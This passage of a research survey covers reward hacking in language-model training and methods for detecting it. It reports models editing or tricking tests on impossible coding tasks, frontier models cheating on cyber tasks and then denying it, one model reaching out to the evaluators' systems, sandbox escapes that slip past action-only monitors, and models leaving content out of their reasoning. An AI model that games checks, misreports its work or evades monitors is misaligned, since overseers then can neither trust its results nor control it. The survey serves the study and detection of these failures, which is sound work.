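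*Physics of RL*, a post presenting a mathematical toy model, goes further and argues that variety can help reward-seeking spread. It divides attempts into those where the agent reasons about reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills. The two compete according to their success rates, as in the earlier model of a sound method and a shortcut. The post also assumes that each approach improves with practice at its own speed, and that practice on one kind of task partly transfers to others.

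With a single kind of task, reward-seeking can prevail over task-specific skills by starting with a higher success rate or by learning fast enough to catch up. Transfer matters more when there are many kinds of task. In the post's simulations, greater variety made reward-seeking more likely to prevail, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills. Variety could also make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start. Each time its starting probability fell tenfold, the number of kinds of task had to grow by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to still prevail.

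A small example shows how variety could have this effect when compute is fixed, so that adding kinds of task leaves less training for each. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 rounds of training and divides them equally among N kinds of task. If a share k of the practice on one kind carries over to each of the others, the practice that counts toward any one kind is

1,000 × (k + (1 − k)/N) rounds.

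Let k be 0.05 for task-specific methods and 0.8 for working out what the grader rewards. After n rounds of relevant practice, let the success rates be 1 − e^(−n/100) for the task-specific method and 1 − e^(−n/400) for the grader-focused one, so the agent learns the task-specific method four times as fast.

| Kinds of task | Relevant practice, specific method | Success rate | Relevant practice, grader-focused method | Success rate |
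|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 rounds | almost 100% | 1,000 rounds | 92% |
| 10 | 145 rounds | 77% | 820 rounds | 87% |
| 50 | 69 rounds | 50% | 804 rounds | 87% |

The specific method does better with one kind of task, and training favours it. When there are ten or more kinds, the grader-focused method does better because most of its practice carries over between them, even though it learns more slowly. The example favours the grader-focused method in one respect, because both methods get the same practice. In the toy model, an agent improves at an approach only in proportion to how often the agent uses it, so a rare approach improves slowly at first.

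However, the same calculation applies to any skill or habit that transfers between tasks, such as algebra or checking each step. One commenter on *Physics of RL* made this objection, noting that arithmetic generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training tasks should therefore favour general methods over specific ones, but whether they favour sound reasoning or pleasing the grader depends on which the verifier accepts more often. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of general aims that training might favour about equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

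The toy model also treats the two approaches as separate skills, which the post calls unrealistic. An agent still has to calculate the remainder of a sum to satisfy a grader that checks it. If its mathematical skill also helped the reward-seeking approach, reward-seeking would spread more easily in the model. The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also suggested that the opposite could happen, because if reward-seeking merely relies on the ordinary skill for each task, an agent may gain more by improving that skill than by also learning to think about the grader. The post proposes settling such questions with small language models, in which researchers could measure how much each skill transfers. Apollo Research and its collaborators later offered Trait Selection Decomposition, their framework for measuring training pressures, as a common basis for testing such arguments.

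### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that cheats for reward might also misbehave where cheating brings no reward. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in open models, including a small Olmo model. Misalignment was more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack in its chain of thought.

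Schoen and Nitishinskaya got a different result from the o3 run. They ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on the model and found no misaligned answers and no sign that it had adopted a generally malicious character. This is compatible with MacDiarmid's finding because o3 rarely hacked successfully during that part of training. Repeated rewards for cheating may be enough to produce broad misconduct even if frequent reasoning about graders is not.

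One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training prompt so that it permits the hack. Using the hack then counts as following instructions, so training should do less to reinforce cheating against the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests this is because the training might still reinforce reward-seeking, only tying it to features of the environments that use such prompts.

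Puria also suggests that models may take instructions literally mainly on automatically graded tasks, because they can tell those tasks from ones that people judge. Removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data could then backfire by making it harder for the model to tell the two apart. This is speculation, but a shortcut might spread to every automatically graded task without spreading to other tasks.

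Final-answer training doesn't always produce a measurable preference for the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark's experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that RLVR did make models in this family mention evaluation more often, with about three more weeks of it roughly doubling the rate in the 32-billion-parameter model. Recognizing a test and preferring its grader may therefore develop separately. The null result could also come from the method, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable measurements. They warn that a missing effect on a new model may mean only that the fine-tuning was poorly suited to it.

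## Detecting shortcuts in trained models

The cue test and the renaming test each check for one suspected shortcut. Developers often don't know which shortcuts a model has learned, so researchers have also looked for more general signs. Some of their methods need only a specially built task. Others need the model's chain of thought, and the most demanding require the developer to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer.

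### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Training rewards can't show which accepted answers were wrong. But if a task has no honest solution, an agent that passes must have taken a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two coding benchmarks by making the tests contradict the written instructions.

The "one-off" version changed a single expected result, so a test that required f(2) = 4 might now require f(2) = 5. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added the altered one, so no ordinary function could pass both. The agent could read and edit the tests, and it could submit up to 10 times, with feedback after each failure. Its instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if it found a contradiction. The agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passed.

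Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers kept only the tests that both the original fix and an empty patch failed, which left 349 tasks. They couldn't run this check on the 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm exercises, because those have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 cheated on 49%.

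The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made a function count its own calls so that the function could return a different result the second time.

A model's cheating rate depends on its prompt, whether it can ask for help, and whether it can see the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one, although the prompt made no statistically significant difference on the original problems. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Letting agents give up and ask for human help reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but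 reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones. In the train puzzles, by contrast, harder problems led to more shortcuts. The two results are compatible because an impossible task has no honest solution at any difficulty, and simpler code may make it easier to see how to satisfy the tests.

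A pass shows that the code violates the specification, but not that the agent meant to cheat, since it may have misread the task. It also doesn't show how often the agent takes shortcuts on tasks it can solve, or whether it learned to take them from final-answer training.

In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught them all cheating. Most of them wouldn't admit it when asked, so questioning a model is a poor way to detect shortcuts. AISI also describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

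### Reading the chain of thought

On ordinary tasks, a pass doesn't show whether the model took a shortcut, so a developer can have a judge read the model's reasoning for signs of one. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend it alongside other safety methods but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

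*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested what such a judge misses by training models on tasks with planted shortcuts. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before each question, where it looked like a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. For programming problems, either the prompt contained the solution and an instruction to admit using it, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

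The judge did best when the shortcut took the model some work to use. In a separate experiment, the researchers disguised an answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model had to write out the more complicated calculations to use them, so a judge with 72 billion parameters could spot the shortcut. The judge did badly when the prompt simply stated the answer, because the model could copy it without writing anything revealing.

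A model can also write its reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen. One problem asked how many carrots a horse can earn by jumping around a chessboard, and the correct answer, 0, appeared in front of the question. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then appeared to correct itself and answered 0. On another problem, a model that had learned the negative-number trick reached 22 and submitted −22. Only the minus sign in the final answer came from the shortcut, and the rest of the text was an ordinary attempt at the problem.

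Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found that models can exploit subtle cues in the prompt while their chains of thought remain plausible.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector's F1 score combines precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of shortcuts it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. In one comparison, a judge model's F1 levelled off near 0.7 on mathematics and stayed below 0.1 on code. On mathematics, the judge relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, which helps explain why stronger models were harder to catch. Larger judges did better, but a judge with 72 billion parameters had little advantage over one with 14 billion.

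Cheating is also harder to detect in longer tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 transcripts of agents that had passed impossible tests. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to make a database tool stop relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required it to prefer an outdated name. The agent complied with the test and described the change as preserving backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, although the change defeated the purpose of the task.

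### Models that need less written reasoning

A judge also has less to read if the model can solve the problem without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

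*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate that is similar but less precise. It finds that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The paper quotes AISI's figure for mathematics as 30 minutes rather than 40. Either figure is far above the same researchers' earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

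If a model answers the remainder question without showing any working, a judge that reads only the text can't tell whether the model guessed or calculated the answer internally.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't establish how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this control to reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It links the ability to reason without writing to better pretraining and some changes in architecture, and concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

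Monitoring only an agent's actions is also becoming less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest of these, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

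### How early a model settles on its answer

Wang and colleagues propose another approach, Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), which doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is convincing. A shortcut is usually easier than solving the problem, so a model that takes one should be able to earn the reward early in its reasoning, however much it then writes.

The method starts with a model's complete attempt at a problem. The experimenter cuts the reasoning at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60% of its length, and adds the markers that normally end the reasoning and introduce the answer. This forces the model to answer immediately. On mathematics problems, the model answers five times at each cut, and the training verifier scores the answers. On programming problems, it writes one program at each cut, and the score is normally the fraction of tests the program passes.

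The experimenter then plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve, from 0 to 1. A high score means the model could have earned the reward early. TRACE flags an attempt if it scores higher than the starting model's average, assuming the starting model hadn't yet learned the shortcut.

Like TRACE, the causal importance measure cuts the model's reasoning short, but it measures how much the answer changes. TRACE measures whether the early answers would earn the reward, even if they differ from the final one. This is how it detects the negative-number trick, where the model might answer −3 at one cut and −22 at the next, but the faulty verifier accepts both.

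In one comparison on mathematics, TRACE's F1 came close to 1, while the judge's levelled off near 0.7. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics training data contained leaked answers. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6. The length of the reasoning did not help detect the shortcut, because length changed in much the same way whether or not the model had learned it.

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for a planted shortcut as if they didn't know what it was. They sorted attempts into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked answers, but not when they grouped the attempts by the judge's verdicts instead. However, they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so the experiment is better evidence that TRACE sorts attempts well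 than that it can uncover an unknown shortcut.

### Measuring commitment with entropy

TRACE is slow because it needs several answers at every cut, and it needs a verifier to score them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both requirements by measuring how concentrated the model's probabilities are. After each reasoning step, they force the model to the point where it would begin its answer and read off the probability p(i) of every token i it could write next. The entropy of this distribution is

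H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over all tokens i.

Entropy, H, is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS) is −H, so a higher score means stronger commitment. As with TRACE, the researchers plot the score over the reasoning and take the area under the curve.

Suppose the remainder question is problem 14 in a dataset where each problem's number is also its answer. One agent has learned to copy the number and assigns 90% probability to 14 before it writes any reasoning. Another agent solves the problem. By 60% of the way through its reasoning, it has worked out that the remainder is even, which leaves 10 of the 20 possible answers. By 80%, it has worked out that the sum ends in 4, so the remainder must be 4 or 14. If each answer is a single token and entropy is measured in bits, the results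 might look like this.

| Reasoning kept | Copying agent, forced answers accepted | Copying agent, entropy | Honest agent, forced answers accepted | Honest agent, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 0 of 5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

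Joining the points with straight lines gives TRACE scores of 0.98 for the copying agent and 0.18 for the honest one. The DACS areas are about −0.2 and −3.0, respectively. Both methods clearly separate the two agents, even if the copying agent writes out a flawless derivation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler measures of confidence, including the probability the model gave to the true answer. That probability worked well when the model had learned to copy leaked answers in mathematics, but it failed with a biased verifier because the shortcut then led to wrong answers.

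Another method was to ask the model whether its answer would pass. In five of six tests, models that had taken shortcuts tended to report less confidence than models that hadn't. The researchers interpret this as deliberate underreporting. The lower confidence could also be honest, since a model that has copied an answer has little evidence of its own that the answer is right.

### Comparing the detectors

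Zhang and colleagues compared the entropy score with TRACE and with GPT-4o as a judge in three settings. In the first, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, and that value was always correct. In the second, the model had trained on data in which the answer appeared without explanation at the start of every prompt. In the third, it had trained with a biased verifier that accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing "2" in code. The code questions came from CRUXEval, a benchmark on understanding and running short programs.

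The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task and detector | Hint in the prompt | Pattern in the data | Biased verifier | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-4o judge | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.602 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics, TRACE | 0.658 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 3.82 |
| Mathematics, entropy score | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.35 |
| Code, GPT-4o judge | 0.627 | 0.384 | 0.522 | 0.18 |
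| Code, TRACE | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.738 | 3.71 |
| Code, entropy score | 0.633 | 0.748 | 0.796 | 0.21 |

TRACE and the entropy score detect the shortcut about equally well on mathematics when the model has learned it in training. On code, the entropy score had the higher F1 in all three settings, and the same was true for two other models. It was also about 11 times as fast as TRACE on mathematics and 18 times as fast on code, so it is more practical for screening many attempts.

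The results for hints in the prompt are weaker than they look, because a detector that flagged every attempt would have an F1 of 0.667 if half of the attempts were shortcuts. All three detectors scored below that on code, and only the entropy score exceeded it on mathematics.

Some of the errors in this setting may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. Suppose a model ignores the hint and gets the question right half the time. If it tries once with the hint and once without, it will be right only with the hint a quarter of the time, and those correct answers will be mislabeled as shortcuts. This should matter less when training has taught the model to depend on the shortcut.

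The comparison also gives the two timing methods an advantage over the judge, because Zhang and colleagues chose those methods' alarm thresholds using labelled examples of the same shortcut. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have such examples and would need a rule like TRACE's original threshold, which might perform worse.

Reward models, which score responses to reflect human preferences, can also miss these shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues tested two highly ranked ones on attempts with leaked answers. Both tended to give higher scores to responses with fluent reasoning, even when the answer came from the leak. Adding a plain warning to attempts flagged by the entropy method made both models score honest solutions higher more often. A warning with a numerical probability helped less.

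### False alarms and missed shortcuts

A model may settle on an answer early because the question is easy. Wang and colleagues note that TRACE doesn't suit problems a model can solve without written reasoning, or multiple-choice questions, where it can often guess. TRACE would probably raise many false alarms on Yu and colleagues' models, which kept their accuracy on some tasks even as their written reasoning stopped affecting the answer, and on GPT-6 Astra when it can solve a problem internally. This weakness, like the judge's, should therefore grow as models improve.

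Training can also make a model write more than it needs to, which raises its TRACE score even when it solves problems without shortcuts. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained model with the starting model on questions known to have no shortcut, but they haven't tested the correction. If the starting model already takes shortcuts, however, its average score will be too high and TRACE will flag too few attempts.

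Both timing methods can miss a guess that comes at the end. If an agent works on the remainder question without reaching an answer and then happens to guess 14, its forced answers will mostly fail until the last cut and its entropy will stay high, so it will look much like the honest agent in the example. Neither method works on a model that writes no reasoning, such as one small model that Wang and colleagues trained on code.

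The entropy score is also weak because it covers only the first token of the answer. If a tokeniser splits 14 into "1" and "4", a model that has only narrowed the answer to between 10 and 19 will appear fully committed. If every possible answer is a list that begins with the same bracket, entropy is low from the start. This may help explain why the method does worse on code, although Zhang and colleagues point more generally to answer length.

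Training a model against any of these detectors can also teach it to hide the shortcut instead of giving it up.

The planted shortcuts may be easier to detect than natural ones. A leaked answer works every time and takes almost no effort to use, so a model that relies on it can answer immediately. But an agent that looks for a bug fix in a project's version history has to run several commands before it finds anything to copy, so it may settle on its answer as late as one that writes the fix itself. Both timing studies also used models that answer in a single response without tools. Agents that have learned to search version history would be a harder test, and researchers could tell from the commands which fixes the agents had probably copied.

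## Rewarding intermediate steps

An agent that copies a bug fix from a project's version history earns the same final-answer reward as one that writes the fix itself. A process reward could distinguish the two because it scores the steps as well as the result. But the agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in how the steps are scored.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. For final-answer training, the model attempted each problem 96 times and then learned to imitate attempts that reached the right answer. In the simplest form of process feedback, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

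They also trained scorers that rate a solution after every step. An outcome scorer learns from whether the final answer was right, while a *process reward model* learns from labels on the steps. People produced those labels by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a scorer chose among them. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

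| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome scorer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then step scores | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

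The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers at similar rates, but the one trained on final answers reached more of its correct answers through faulty steps. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied to get the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of reasoning errors requires process feedback or a scorer that imitates it. They compare an error rate of 12.4% for final-answer training with 3.8% for their best process-based method. But a model that first imitated human solutions and was then trained only on final answers had a rate of 3.7%. The human solutions seem to account for most of the difference, and scoring steps during reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement. The error rates are uncertain because the raters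 often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

In 2023, a larger study by Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on step rewards for agents that retrieve documents, credits them with first showing that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning. They used harder competition problems and 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the earlier study. Their step scorer picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative set of test problems. But the scorer chose among finished solutions, so the agent had no chance to learn to fool it.

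Models have improved a great deal since 2022, when the 70-billion-parameter model solved 63.6% of GSM8K on a single attempt after final-answer training. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a model with half a billion parameters reached 63.7% after training on step rewards. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, including any step that corrected it. This rule suits newer models less well because they have learned to catch their own mistakes.

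Step rewards did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. As Cui, Yuan and colleagues noted in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), the leading models of the time relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards. One reason is that a correct step is hard to define. Trying an approach that fails can be useful if it rules that approach out, but a scorer that penalises every wrong step would discourage the attempt.

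### Where step scores come from

Human labels are the most direct source of rewards for intermediate steps. They are expensive, especially for advanced mathematics, and people make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in a set of 800,000 are wrong.

Developers can score a step without human labelling by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and calculating the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Qian and colleagues had a model finish each attempt several times from a point near its end.

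*MM-PRM* (2025) applies this idea to mathematics problems with images. The method treats a step as reliable if continuations from it often reach the right answer.

That inference can fail. Suppose a step is wrong, and let r be the chance that a continuation notices and repairs the mistake. If it doesn't, let g be the chance that it reaches the right answer anyway. The expected score is then

r + (1 − r)g.

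On a yes-or-no question, the chance g of reaching the correct answer without repairing a mistake may be about 0.5. If continuations repair the mistake 20% of the time (r = 0.2), the wrong step scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A correct step at the start of a long derivation could score only 0.45 if continuations often run out of space. A scorer trained on these values would learn to rate the wrong step higher. The problem gets worse as models improve at repairing mistakes. If r rises to 0.9, the wrong step scores 0.95.

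Sampling also adds noise. With eight continuations, a step whose true success rate is 50% will score at most 25% or at least 75% about 29% of the time. *FreePRM* (2025) warns that such noisy labels can make a scorer worse. Using more continuations reduces the noise but not the bias, and Cui and colleagues estimate that existing methods need about ten times as many attempts for each step.

Cui and colleagues propose a cheaper method called PRIME, which derives step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. The scorer, π_φ, is a language model, and a frozen reference model, π_ref, provides a comparison. The score for a whole solution y is

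r(y) = β × log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)).

Training adjusts the scorer so that solutions with correct answers get high scores and the others get low ones. As in the policy gradient, the logarithm splits this into a sum with one term for each token:

r(y_t) = β × log(π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)).

Each term is the reward for its token. If β is 0.05 and the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The reward is negative if the scorer gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does.

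PRIME adds these token rewards to the ordinary final-answer reward. It also retrains the scorer on each new batch of attempts, so the scorer can learn that a trick no longer correlates with correct answers. On difficult math problems, PRIME improved performance by 6.9% over training with final-answer rewards alone and needed 2.5 times fewer samples.

Retraining makes the scorer harder to exploit, but it doesn't fix flaws in the final-answer check. If the verifier accepts any answer containing "python", the scorer will learn to give high scores to tokens that lead to "python". A correct answer also trains the scorer the same way whether it came from a lucky guess or a derivation. PRIME can therefore distribute credit across the steps more usefully without checking whether any step is sound.

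Rewarding intermediate steps matters more for some tasks than for others. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome scorer agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier than calculating the final answer internally. They expected the scorer to match step labels more closely in mathematics than in other subjects, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. The match should be weaker on questions whose answers can be guessed.

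Later evidence also suggests that outcome labels can't fully replace step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) removed the step labels from its scorer's training data. The scorer's ability to choose the best of several solutions fell by only 0.2 points, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the mistakes that people marked, fell by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning with the scorer did 3.8 points worse.

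An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which developed the theory behind PRIME, found that extra step labels brought no improvement. However, those labels came from Math-Shepherd, which generates them by sampling continuations and checking their final answers. The result therefore doesn't show that step labels independent of final answers would be useless.

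### Bonuses that preserve the best strategy

A carelessly designed reward for intermediate steps can do harm even when it is based on accurate information about those steps. Suppose an agent can answer the remainder question correctly 90% of the time by working through the formula, and its tools don't help. To encourage tool use, the developer adds 0.1 to the reward for every call, up to 12 calls. An agent that makes 12 pointless calls and then guesses receives 1.2 for the calls and an average of 0.05 for its answer, which is more than the average of 0.9 it would receive by working through the formula without tools.

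In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem, called *potential-based shaping*. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Language-model training often sets it to 1, and the potential must be 0 once the attempt ends.

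With γ = 1, the bonuses over an attempt with T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate Φ terms cancel. Since Φ(s_T) is 0, the total reward for every attempt at the question changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of strategies stays the same. A similar cancellation works for other values of γ.

In the tool example, the developer could set Φ to 0.1 times the number of calls so far. The agent would still earn 0.1 at each call, but it would lose 1.2 when it gave its final answer after 12 calls.

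| Strategy | Answer reward only | With 0.1 per call | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the answer without tools | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Make 12 pointless calls, then derive it | 0.90 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Make 12 pointless calls, then guess | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

If the software stops an attempt at the length limit without taking back the potential, the agent can keep the bonuses by never answering.

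Shaping can still help an agent learn, because it changes when the rewards arrive. At any point in an attempt, the remaining shaped rewards add up to the final-answer reward minus the current potential. If the potential is a good forecast of success, the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises that forecast. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 55% immediately receives a reward of 0.30. Standard GRPO, which adds up each attempt's rewards and compares the totals, would lose this benefit, because shaping changes every total by the same constant and subtracting the group average removes it.

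The same property prevents shaping from removing a shortcut. If copying an answer key is the best strategy under the final-answer reward, it remains the best after shaping. To discourage shortcuts, the developer has to change which strategy gets the most reward. The penalty for needless calls, Proof-of-Use and the reward for causal importance are all meant to do this. The theorem doesn't cover such changes, so wrong step scores could make a bad strategy get the most reward.

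Another option is to judge each step on its own merits and ignore later rewards. Uesato and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to tamper with feedback. An assistant trained on overall user satisfaction could gain by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't add to the reward for the action that caused it. The approach depends on people being able to recognise a good action before seeing its results.

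### Mixing step and answer rewards

Most developers who use step rewards keep the final-answer reward, so they have to decide how much weight to give each. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tested several mixtures of the two on GSM8K with the half-billion-parameter model. Its step reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A program can compute this reward without a learned scorer, but the reward gives no credit for a valid calculation that the reference solution doesn't use.

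| Weight on steps | Accuracy | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only intermediate steps gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning, according to the paper's results table. In the abstract, the validity result is reversed. The model trained this way wrote long solutions that repeated work and contradicted themselves. Keeping a small reward for the final answer apparently prevented this with little loss of accuracy.

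The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so 22% is 10 solutions and 60% is 27. The difference between those two is probably real, but the difference between 56% and 60% is only two solutions. The rise in CoT-Pass@1 isn't separate evidence of better reasoning, because this study's version of the measure requires only a correct final answer.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, tested mixtures on different kinds of reasoning. They trained a model with 107 million parameters on artificial stories about people who give, lend, sell and break things. In deductive tasks, the model followed events forward to find out, for example, who owned a coin at the end. In abductive tasks, it worked backwards to find a missing event or starting fact. A correct answer earned

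λP + (1 − λ),

where P is 1 if the written reasoning matched the reference completely and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earned nothing, however good the reasoning. With λ at 0.8, a correct answer earned 1 with matching reasoning and 0.2 without it.

When λ was 0, so that only the final answer counted, training made the model worse at abductive tasks. This happened with both training datasets. Raising λ to 0.2 was enough to reverse this decline, while the model did best on deductive tasks at 0.8.

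Zhu and colleagues count a solution as correct only if its reasoning also matches the reference, so a model that kept giving the right answers but stopped writing out the expected steps would appear to have lost the ability. Their experiment shows that final-answer training can erode a form of reasoning the model already had, but not that the model's answers got worse. They also ran the training only once in each setting.

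Some evidence suggests that checking reasoning can also improve answers. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to Cui's method of the same name, describes training in which a large model judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 41.7% accuracy after this training, compared with 37.1% when rewarded only for correct answers. A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 47.1%, compared with 43.2%. The researchers attribute the gains to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. The gains were particularly large on hard benchmarks such as the 2024 AIME, where the smaller model scored 29.6% instead of 21.0%.

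### Scoring tool calls

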